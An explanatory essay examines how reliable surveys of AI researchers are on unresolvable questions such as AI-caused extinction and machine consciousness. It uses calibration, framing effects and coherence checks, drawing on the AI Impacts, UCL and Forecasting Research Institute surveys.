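# How reliable are expert opinion surveys on questions nobody has a track record on?

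## What are these surveys, and why can their answers not be checked?

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for their judgement, often as a probability, on a question the available data do not settle. Researchers have polled AI specialists about the future of their field since at least 2009. Some now ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or whether a machine could have experiences. Nobody who answers such questions has a track record, meaning a set of past answers to similar questions that someone has scored against what turned out to be true.

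In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the questions. One version asked respondents how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. If a researcher types "5", what has she reported?

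A respondent who answered 5% may have held a worked-out view for years, or she may have picked the number in ten seconds to mean "small, but I wouldn't rule it out". Quick answers are probably common, since only about one respondent in ten claimed to have thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. She may also mean that she would consider odds of 19 to 1 a fair bet, though it is unclear how such a bet could be settled. Her written answer is the same in every case. The question also had no closing date, so there is no day on which anyone could check her answer.

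### What a weather forecaster gets that she does not

A weather forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain learns by the next evening whether it fell. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) matched almost 13 million rain forecasts, collected from three American providers over two years, with records from 734 weather stations. They found errors that the forecasts alone could not have revealed. When The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, which was more often than after a forecast of 80%. The company also avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed viewers would take them for an admission of ignorance, although 50% is a strong statement when it rained in only about 22% of the periods in the data. CustomWeather's forecasts for a week or more ahead were nearly worthless. When the researchers told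 its founder, he traced the fault to the way the company derived probabilities from rainfall totals and agreed that the method needed work.

In *Forecast verification*, an online guide, meteorologists compare a forecast to an experiment, which is incomplete until its result is known. By that standard, the researcher's "5" is incomplete.

Scoring measures two qualities, and a forecaster can have either without the other. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. About one in five of the things that a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% happens. The other is what meteorologists call resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate rainier days from drier ones.

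Take 100 days, with rain on 30 of them. Anna says 30% every morning. Ben says 10% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 5 of those; he says 50% on the other 50, and it rains on 25. Carla sorts the days exactly as Ben does but exaggerates, saying 20% for the drier half and 80% for the wetter half. The usual penalty, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

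penalty = variability of the weather + miscalibration − resolution

| Forecaster | Variability | Miscalibration | Resolution | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Carla | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The variability is 0.3 × 0.7, which no forecaster can change. Ben gets 0.04 because each of his groups is 20 percentage points from the overall rate, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. Carla's forecasts miss the true frequency by 10 points in one group and 30 in the other, and the average of 0.1 squared and 0.3 squared is 0.05.

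Anna is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing beyond the average. Carla knows as much as Ben but still scores worse than Anna. Carla's fault is easy to repair, because anyone who has her record can read her 80% as 50%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always fix calibration this way but can never add resolution that the forecasts lack.

Correcting the forecasts this way requires a track record, though. Events that AI researchers give a 5% chance might happen one time in five, or one time in two hundred, and nobody has a record of earlier 5% forecasts from which to work out the actual rate. A single outcome wouldn't help much either, because a 5% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not happening, and calibration can only be measured over many forecasts.

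People who run forecasting contests also use "resolution" to mean the point at which a question gets an agreed answer and the forecasts can be scored. A question about tomorrow's rain resolves tomorrow. Until questions about extinction or machine consciousness resolve, nobody can measure the calibration of the answers or tell whether a forecaster is more like Ben or Anna.

### Where experts learn to judge well

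The missing record would be less of a worry if we had another reason to think the experts were good at this kind of question. Psychologists know a fair amount about where such skill comes from, and the best-known account is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They had expected to disagree, but both concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback.

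Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test does. Stock pickers fail the regularity condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same class, based on a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that found highly educated specialists no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

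Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had come to a similar view by comparing occupations. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. He attributed the difference more to the task than to the person. Experts do well when they judge stable things rather than changing situations or human behaviour, when the same problems recur, and when they learn how accurate their judgements were. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of his lists, depending on which part of their job he looked at. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and suspect that it is the rule. Even weather forecasters are better at predicting rain and temperature than hail.

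An AI researcher's expertise is presumably fractionated too. She gets quick, clear feedback on whether a change to a model improved it, and after some years she probably judges well what to try next. Predicting extinction has almost every feature that Shanteau links to poor expert judgment. Extinction can happen at most once, depends on what companies and governments do as well as on machines, and gives forecasters no feedback. Grace and colleagues concede much of this, describing their respondents as experts in AI research and not in forecasting it.

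Putting numbers on a hunch can be reasonable. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that American weather forecasters, who got feedback on their forecasts, could give trustworthy subjective probabilities. A feeling of confidence is no substitute for that feedback. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. He learned that his assessments were close to useless only because the training school sent back statistics, and even then the feeling of insight did not go away.

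A fair objection is that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, while survey respondents can instead reason, by extrapolating trends or working through an argument step by step. Kahneman and Klein's conditions remove only one reason to trust respondents' answers, the assumption that long experience in the field must have taught them something about the question. They don't show that the answers are wrong. I think this objection is strongest for the minority of respondents who have done that reasoning, but a survey average mixes their answers with everyone else's.

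Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise. By that definition, nobody is an expert on human extinction. Survey organisers therefore have to use a different test, usually publications, so they select people for their proven skill in research and ask them to make forecasts.

### Why the record is missing

Tomorrow's researchers could build a track record on some of these questions and not on others.

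Forecasts of extinction are hard to check because the event is unique and possibly far off. Adding a date helps a little. If the question is about extinction by 2100, people alive in 2101 can score the answers, but the scores would barely separate one forecast from another. A researcher who said 5% would get a Brier penalty of 0.0025, and one who said 0.5% would get 0.000025. Both scores are excellent, although the forecasts differ by a factor of ten. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the answers, so the only scores anyone can ever calculate will favor low numbers. The AI Impacts wording also includes permanent disempowerment, which might leave people to do the scoring, but they would still have to agree that it was permanent.

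Machine consciousness poses a different problem because there is no agreed way to measure it, and waiting does not produce one. Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that science cannot currently answer directly whether a machine is conscious, because no theory of consciousness is generally accepted, even for humans. Theories differ on whether consciousness begins a few weeks into gestation or after birth, and doctors misdiagnose patients who are aware but cannot respond. Asking the machine is little help, since developers train language models on human descriptions of experience and then steer what the models say about themselves.

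Suppose a survey asks for the probability that some AI system will have subjective experience (that there will be something it is like to be that system) by 2034. In 2035, experts may still disagree about whether it happened. They already disagree about current systems. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a framework for rating how prepared countries are for sentient AI, cites an argument that current language agents may already qualify if one leading theory is right. If scientists eventually agreed on a measure and could apply it to older systems, they could quickly score decades of old answers, but until then the answers cannot be checked, even after the date has passed.

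Other questions are partly about concepts or values, so no future discovery would be enough to settle them. Comșa describes a long dispute over functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system's workings. One well-known objection is that functionalism implies that a nation of people passing signals like neurons would, as a whole, feel pain. Two philosophers could agree on every physical fact about that nation, or about a computer, and still disagree on whether it feels anything. Surveys also ask about values. AI Impacts, for instance, asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. An organiser could make a conceptual question scorable by setting a definition, but respondents would then be answering the organiser's version of the question and might reject the definition. Pure value questions cannot be scored, though a reader can still ask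 whether the answers are consistent and what reasons support them.

Real survey questions combine these problems. A question about "disempowerment" needs a definition of the term, and a question about extinction needs a date. A question about whether advanced AI will be good or bad for humanity in the long run needs both, along with a view of what is good.

### "The field thinks so" and "it is probably so"

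A survey can support the claim that a field holds a certain view, or the quite different claim that the view is probably true.

Other researchers can check a survey's claim about what experts in a field think by running another survey. The claim can be wrong, for example, if the organisers invite the wrong people or if a small change in wording changes the answers. Grace and colleagues make this kind of claim when they write that concern about existential risk is not confined to a small number of experts, and their data bear on it directly.

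The claim about truth needs all of that, plus a reason to believe that what the field thinks tends to match what will happen. A track record could supply that reason, but nobody has one on these questions. Grace and colleagues say that the predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth. They defend them as one piece of evidence among several, arguing that people who know the technology are well placed to make educated guesses.

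O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for predictions. They think it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Their own survey, run from University College London (UCL), asked about attitudes and worries instead, which is closer to what a survey can establish. But they too draw advice from it, urging policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. The survey can show which risks researchers worry about most, but not whether those risks are the largest. On that question, the UCL respondents have no more of a track record than respondents to other surveys.

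### The main surveys

Grace and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 editions of the AI Impacts survey together and compare them with one from 2016. In the persuasion tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, subject experts and superforecasters debated and estimated extinction risks. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions.

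*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports what AI researchers and members of the US public said about consciousness in AI. Caviola and Saad surveyed a small group of specialists about "digital minds", meaning computer systems with experiences of their own. Francken and colleagues had earlier surveyed people attending a conference on consciousness in 2018 and 2019, and one of their questions was whether machines could be conscious.

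| Survey | Year | Respondents | Replies | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | 738 | Dates and probabilities, including extinction; some ratings |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | As in 2022, with new questions on risks |
| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters; experts on AI, nuclear and biological risk; general existential-risk experts | 88; 59; 15 | Probability of extinction by a set date, with debate |
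| UCL survey | 2024 | Authors of AI-related preprints | 4,260 | Agree-or-disagree statements, lists of risks and benefits, one open question on worries |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Published 2025 | AI researchers; US public | 582; 838 | Probability of AI with subjective experience by set dates |
| Caviola and Saad | Published 2025 | Specialists in digital minds, AI, forecasting and philosophy | 67 | Probability that digital minds are possible, and that they exist by set dates |

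## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

A framing effect occurs when a change in wording or format that should not matter changes the answers. Researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer, which makes it one of the few errors anyone can detect in forecasts of extinction. They split respondents at random, give each group a different version of the same question and compare the answers. Apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in the version they saw, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording or format.

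### Asking for a year or for a percentage

In 2023 Grace and colleagues ran this test on every question about when AI would reach a milestone. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would be until machines had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone. They asked the other half how likely machines were to reach it within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent got the same format throughout the survey.

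A respondent with a settled view should give matching answers whether she is asked for a date or a probability. If she thought in 2023 that machines had a 50% chance of doing every human task by 2043, she would answer "20 years" when asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years.

The two groups gave different forecasts, for example of when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The chance reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, among people who gave dates, and after 34 years, in 2057, among people who gave percentages. The survey's headline date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups, so using only one format would have made it seven years earlier or ten years later.

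Nobody has established why the dates differ. One possible reason is that asking when an event will reach a 50% chance presupposes that such a date will come, while respondents asked for the chance of it happening in the next ten years can simply give a low number.

The percentage format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Because the difference runs in the same direction each time, the surveys can still show whether forecasts have changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the pooled date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The researchers found a significant shift among only the respondents who gave dates, so the choice of format cannot explain it. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the 2022 pooled date.

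Still, the gap between formats is larger than that 13-year shift, although much smaller than the gap between dates for "all tasks" and "all jobs". Recruiting more people would narrow the margins of error around the figures of 17 and 34 years, which cover chance variation in who answered, but it would not bring the figures closer together. Grace and colleagues note that their 2023 forecast has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one only because more people replied, not because respondents agreed more.

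*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* used the same two formats for its questions about when AI might become conscious. It also gave respondents a short guide to percentages, in which 100% means certain, above 50% means more likely than not, and 0% means that the thing will certainly never happen. The guide doesn't help respondents distinguish a 1 in 50 chance from a 1 in a million chance, and much of the disagreement on questions about extinction is within that range.

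### Five percent, or 1 in 15 million

The largest framing effect in this field comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 persuasion tournament. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100, given as a percentage, was 5%.

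In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample the question in a different way. It first showed them ten known probabilities, including the chance that a fair coin lands tails (1 in 2), that a person dies from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The report released with the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives both sets of medians.

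| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The 750,000-fold difference between wordings is for extinction from any cause, but the difference for AI alone is nearly as large. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed only sixfold on extinction from any cause. Taken literally, the "1 in X" answers mean that college graduates thought humanity was 50 times less likely to go extinct this century than one person was to be killed by lightning.

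The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it is hard to know which made the difference. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) gives reasons to distrust both formats for small risks. Percentages below 1% are awkward because they need decimals. With "1 in X", some people think a bigger X means a bigger risk, so they judge 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. The paper advises against asking readers to compare such figures and suggests giving a risk in several formats.

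The examples may have mattered more than the format. Reading about lightning and presidents gave people a rough sense of how unlikely rare events are, and the median answer was close to the figure for presidents. People who answered in percentages saw no examples and had only a scale whose familiar numbers run from 1 to 99. The institute could separate the two effects by showing one group the examples as percentages, with death by lightning at about 0.0003%, and asking another group for "1 in X" without examples.

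AI's share of the danger hardly changed between the two formats. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in one format and half of it in the other. This comparison is rough, because medians from separate questions don't necessarily add up to the median for the total. But it suggests that the wording affected these respondents' estimates of how large the dangers are more than their view of how AI compares with other dangers.

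The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, does not claim to know which format is better. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the tournament's own numbers could be too high or too low.

### Do AI researchers make the same mistake?

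If AI researchers answer like these college graduates, the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey could mean almost anything. Katja Grace, who leads that survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she thinks this is unlikely to be a big issue. Her simplest argument is that a researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels she should type a whole number, would type 0 or 1 rather than 5.

The college graduates' answers are a problem for this argument, because their median was also 5% and still fell to 1 in 15 million. Unless the follow-up reached a different mix of people, some of those who had typed 5 or more must later have given a tiny number.

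A median can fall a long way when only a few people change their answers, so there may not have been many of them. Suppose 100 people answer: 45 type less than 5, ten type exactly 5 and 45 type more. The median is 5. Suppose also that all 45 low answers and six of the fives really stand for one chance in millions. When the organiser asks again in a format that lets people say so, the median drops to one in millions, although only six of the 55 people who typed 5 or more have changed their answers.

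Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but says this doesn't affect the median. That is true only if nearly everyone who answered 5% meant it. She could be right that most of them did, and the median could still fall sharply in another format.

Her second argument is stronger. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and if "5%" means less than 1%, it is unclear what those answers mean. It would also be odd if plenty of people believed in a risk above 10% and almost nobody in one near 5%. This argument is a better defense of the mean than of the 5% median, which is the usual headline figure. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, give the mean as 16.2% for the AI Impacts question about extinction or similar disempowerment. Even if every answer of 5% or less stood for zero, the mean would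 stay above 11%, because nobody's answer would fall by more than five percentage points.

Grace also points out that she knows of only one such experiment, and that the lower answers might be no more reliable than the higher ones. Both points are fair. AI researchers are used to working with probabilities, and some have thought about this question for years, so the effect is probably smaller among them. But even if the change of format divided their median by 1,000 instead of 750,000, it would fall from 5% to 1 in 20,000. AI Impacts already assigns question versions at random, so it could easily measure the effect among researchers by giving a few hundred of them the "1 in X" version.

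Grace argues that if the percentage format misled people, those who had thought harder about the subject would have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates. But respondents who said they had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is weak evidence about the format, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time on it, and they may well have thought about it in percentages.

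AI Impacts has more direct evidence on smaller changes of wording. Each respondent to its 2023 survey received one of three versions of the extinction question. One asked about "future AI advances", another added "within the next 100 years", and the third asked about human inability to control future AI systems. Everyone also divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes, including "extremely bad" ones such as extinction. The median for each of the four questions was 5% or 10%. Grace concludes that the finding is robust across versions, and for these changes it is. However, respondents answered all four questions with percentages, and the largest framing effect found so far came from dropping percentages.

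### A probability, or one greatest worry

In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked for written answers instead of numbers. The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 researchers answered it. The team sorted the replies into 51 categories, and only 3.4% of the replies mentioned existential risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the organisers asked the question.

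Both results can be true. Consider a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity, perhaps a century from now, and who sees AI-generated misinformation every day. She says 10% when asked for a probability and misinformation when asked for her greatest worry. Her answers are consistent, but they put her in the large group in one survey and leave her out of the small group in the other.

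The UCL data show the same pattern for a harm unrelated to extinction. Cybercrime came in the top three when respondents chose from a list of possible harms, but when the same people had to name one worry in their own words, only 0.9% mentioned fraud and 1.2% mentioned security. The coders may have filed some other cybercrime answers under "malicious use", but the drop is steep. About seven people (0.2%) mentioned geopolitics. It would be strange to conclude from this that AI researchers see almost no danger of AI worsening international conflict.

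The percentages also depend on how finely the team divided the categories, so coding choices can act like a framing effect even after people have answered. "Malicious use" led with just 10.6%, and "existential risk" came sixteenth. "Alignment and control", at 4.0%, and "disempowerment", at 1.0%, were separate categories, although the AI Impacts wording covers disempowerment and loss of control as well as extinction. Combined, the three would reach at most 8.4%, since one reply could fall into several categories, and would rank about fourth. Misuse was also split across categories, and the team itself combines four of them to report that nearly a quarter of replies were about how people use AI.

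In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, writes that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. She still concludes that such fears are a small part of the picture. If the question is what researchers worry about most, the data support her. Even the widest count, which adds the replies about "advanced AI" and unspecified "safety", comes to 12% at most.

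A critic of the AI Impacts survey could go further and ask why someone who believed there was a 10% chance of everyone dying would put misinformation first, when the expected harm from extinction is much greater. Some respondents may discount distant events, or worry more about things they can influence. Others may be thinking of something milder than extinction, and Grace grants that the fraction of the estimate that refers to literal extinction may be low. But some may have produced the 10% only because they were asked for a number, and not use it otherwise. The UCL result is a reason to take that possibility seriously, though it cannot show how many people it applies to.

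### The quarrel between the two teams

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines the value of its findings. They object that it treats researchers as forecasters and hides disagreement, and they note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. They add that asking for a probability of extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

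These criticisms are partly right. A respondent who thinks that no meaningful probability exists has no good way to express that as a number. But the AI Impacts team did ask about other risks. More than half of its respondents thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about AI spreading misinformation, strengthening authoritarian control and worsening inequality. Half of all respondents also answered questions about such everyday harms before the survey had mentioned extinction. Disagreement was also visible in the results. Among those who expected good outcomes to be more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones.

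Grace's complaints about the UCL survey mostly concern who took part. She says that its response rate was lower, that the team reported no efforts to reduce or measure bias in who replied, and that its method of selecting researchers was opaque. She also says the team apparently excluded about 20% of completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues report 5,318 completed surveys, of which they analyzed 4,260, and say they kept only those whose respondents had ticked "yes" on a consent form.

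Both teams' criticisms have merit, but neither explains the gap between 3% and 38–51%. The two questions would have produced very different percentages even if the same people had answered both. Both surveys found that AI researchers worry a good deal about misinformation and other present-day harms. The teams disagree about which question readers should care about, and data from the surveys can't settle that.

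### Answers before and after an argument

Things other than wording can also change an answer. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of superhuman AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, for about 35 minutes, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after, and could match both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people who came.

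They had adapted the extinction question from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, against a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares do not present this as a fair comparison. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are probably more worried than most, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. The adapted question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out one of the main reasons for optimism. Attendees chose from seven ranges, whereas the AI researchers had typed a number. The middle range was 40–60%, and people who are unsure may be drawn to the middle of a list. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

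The before-and-after comparison avoids most of these problems, since the same people answered the same question twice. The median moved up by one 20-point range, to 60–80%, but the mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, when Kestin and Soares gave each answer the midpoint of its range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 went up and six went down.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the differences afterwards came from how they responded to it.

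This may not be a framing effect, since a good argument is a legitimate reason to change an answer. But without a control group, we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room where the main speaker had just said that everyone might die. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers, even though the polling was anonymous. They also don't know whether the new answers lasted until the next morning.

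Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a better-controlled test on a more relevant group, 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk, read a short, randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again. Three of the four passages were warnings about the dangers of technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI.

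Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that a short text does not easily shift. That fits the Harvard result for people who already knew the subject. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. People who have just rated a statement may also repeat their answer to appear consistent.

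In Field's first round of ratings, before respondents had read anything, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. That is a sensible position, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But a journalist who had only one of these results could report that most experts are worried or that nearly half think the risks are overstated, depending on which statement the survey had used.

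### What a framing effect proves about the belief behind it

When two formats give different answers to the same question, the gap between them sets a minimum for the error. If one format gives 17 years and another gives 34, at least one of them is wrong by 8.5 years or more. The college graduates' two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, so at least one is too high or too low by a factor of at least about 870. This calculation works even when respondents have no track record and the question hasn't been resolved. But it doesn't show which answer is wrong, and both may be wrong by much more than the minimum.

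So anyone who takes 1 in 15 million, rather than 5%, as what people really think needs a separate argument, such as evidence that people judge rare events better after seeing examples. The experiment shows that one way of measuring opinion is unreliable. It doesn't measure how dangerous AI is, and the danger could be larger or smaller than either median.

The difference between answers in the two formats counts against the idea that most people already have a precise probability in mind and merely report it. Someone who firmly believed in a 5% chance of extinction would fill in "20" when asked for a "1 in X" chance, whatever she had just read about lightning. Those who typed 5 and then wrote an X in the millions probably never had a number in mind. Some may have had a vaguer belief and picked a number that sounded right in each format, and others may have formed their first opinion while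 reading the question.

A vague belief is still information, and a survey could record it accurately by letting people give a range. An opinion formed on the spot reflects the questionnaire more than the field. Individual answers might distinguish the two, though averages cannot. An organiser could ask AI researchers for a percentage, ask the same people for "1 in X" a few weeks later, and count how many of those who first said 5% now write 1 in 20.

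## Do the answers agree with each other?

Framing experiments compare two wordings of one question. A survey that asks several related questions also lets researchers check whether the answers are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. For example, a flood in Paris cannot be more likely than a flood in France. An event cannot be more likely by 2030 than by 2040, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. If a list of outcomes covers every possibility without overlap, their probabilities must add up to 100%.

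The rules hold whatever the world is like, so a reader can apply them to questions that will never resolve. If a forecaster gives Paris 10% and France 5%, at least one number is wrong, and nobody has to wait for the winter to know it. She could also have done better without learning anything about rivers. Changing both forecasts to 7.5% lowers her total Brier penalty whatever happens:

| What happens | Penalty with 10% and 5% | Penalty with 7.5% for both |
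|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0.01250 | 0.01125 |
| Flood in France, but not in Paris | 0.91250 | 0.86125 |
| Flood in Paris | 1.71250 | 1.71125 |

Every incoherent set of forecasts can be improved in this way. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because coherent forecasts can still be wrong. For example, it is coherent to put the chance of extinction at 90% by 2030 and 95% by 2040.

The AI Impacts survey allows a check on whether each respondent's own answers are consistent. For every milestone, people gave three dates, each paired with a probability, and the probability of having reached a milestone cannot fall at later dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found falling probabilities in 555 of 17,793 answers, from 206 of 2,752 people (their paper also gives the number of people as 196). Some of these people probably misread the question, since they also gave sets of three probabilities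 that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing one total among three dates. The team deleted such answers as errors. More than nine in ten respondents gave no falling probabilities, but the test was easy because all three numbers belonged to the same question.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The survey did much worse on a comparison between questions. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation such as accounting is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks.

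In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for jobs, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also large in earlier surveys, at more than 70 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. It doesn't come from the curves that the team fitted to people's answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) used the 2023 answers as respondents had typed them, and the medians show the same gap in both date formats.

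| Median answer in 2023 | All tasks | All jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (jobs) | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, jobs had ten more years than tasks and still got a fifth of the probability.

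Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". And before the question about all jobs, respondents had to make forecasts for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable.

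The assumption about science probably explains little. When Adamczewski recomputed the pooled curves by the team's method, the chance for all jobs was only 20% by 2051, when the chance for all tasks was a little over 50%. If doing every task means being able to do every job, the chance for jobs must be at least the chance of undisrupted science multiplied by the chance for tasks. To get from 50% down to 20%, the chance of undisrupted science would have to be 40% or less. It is hard to believe that respondents put the chance of a major disruption to science before 2051 at 60% or more.

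The order of the questions is a better explanation, but it can't be the full explanation either. The forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers, which respondents made before they reached "all jobs", were also later than the forecast for every task. So was the forecast for one single task. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. That is only three years later than the forecast for every task, and the gap could be chance, since only about 250 people answered each question about a single task. But respondents do not seem to have included every hard task they could think of in "every task".

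Grace and colleagues also estimated when human-level AI would arrive in a third, rougher way. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance in the time they had worked in it, and extended that pace into the future. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all jobs. This favours the earlier date, but only weakly, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

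Articles that report a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Readers of those six would not learn from them that the survey's date for jobs was 69 years later.

### Why naming examples changes a probability

Asking people to think of a hard job before they forecast all jobs may matter because of how people judge probabilities in general. The psychologists Tversky and Koehler set out an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description gets some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and people compare the amounts:

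judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

Spelling out what a description includes tends to add support, because it reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked. Suppose that "death from natural causes" gets 6 units of support and "death from unnatural causes" gets 4, so the judged probability of a natural death is 60%. If the question instead says "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes", those might get 3, 2 and 4 units, for a total of 9. The judged probability then rises to 69%, although the event is the same. Spelling out the alternative as accidents, murder and so on lowers the judged probability of a natural death.

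Tversky and Koehler found that people gave a higher probability to the longer description of natural causes. To test whether people had taken the mention of heart disease as a hint that it was common, they asked people to estimate what percentage of couples had as many children as the last digit of their own phone number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, even though nobody could mistake their own phone number for a hint from the researchers.

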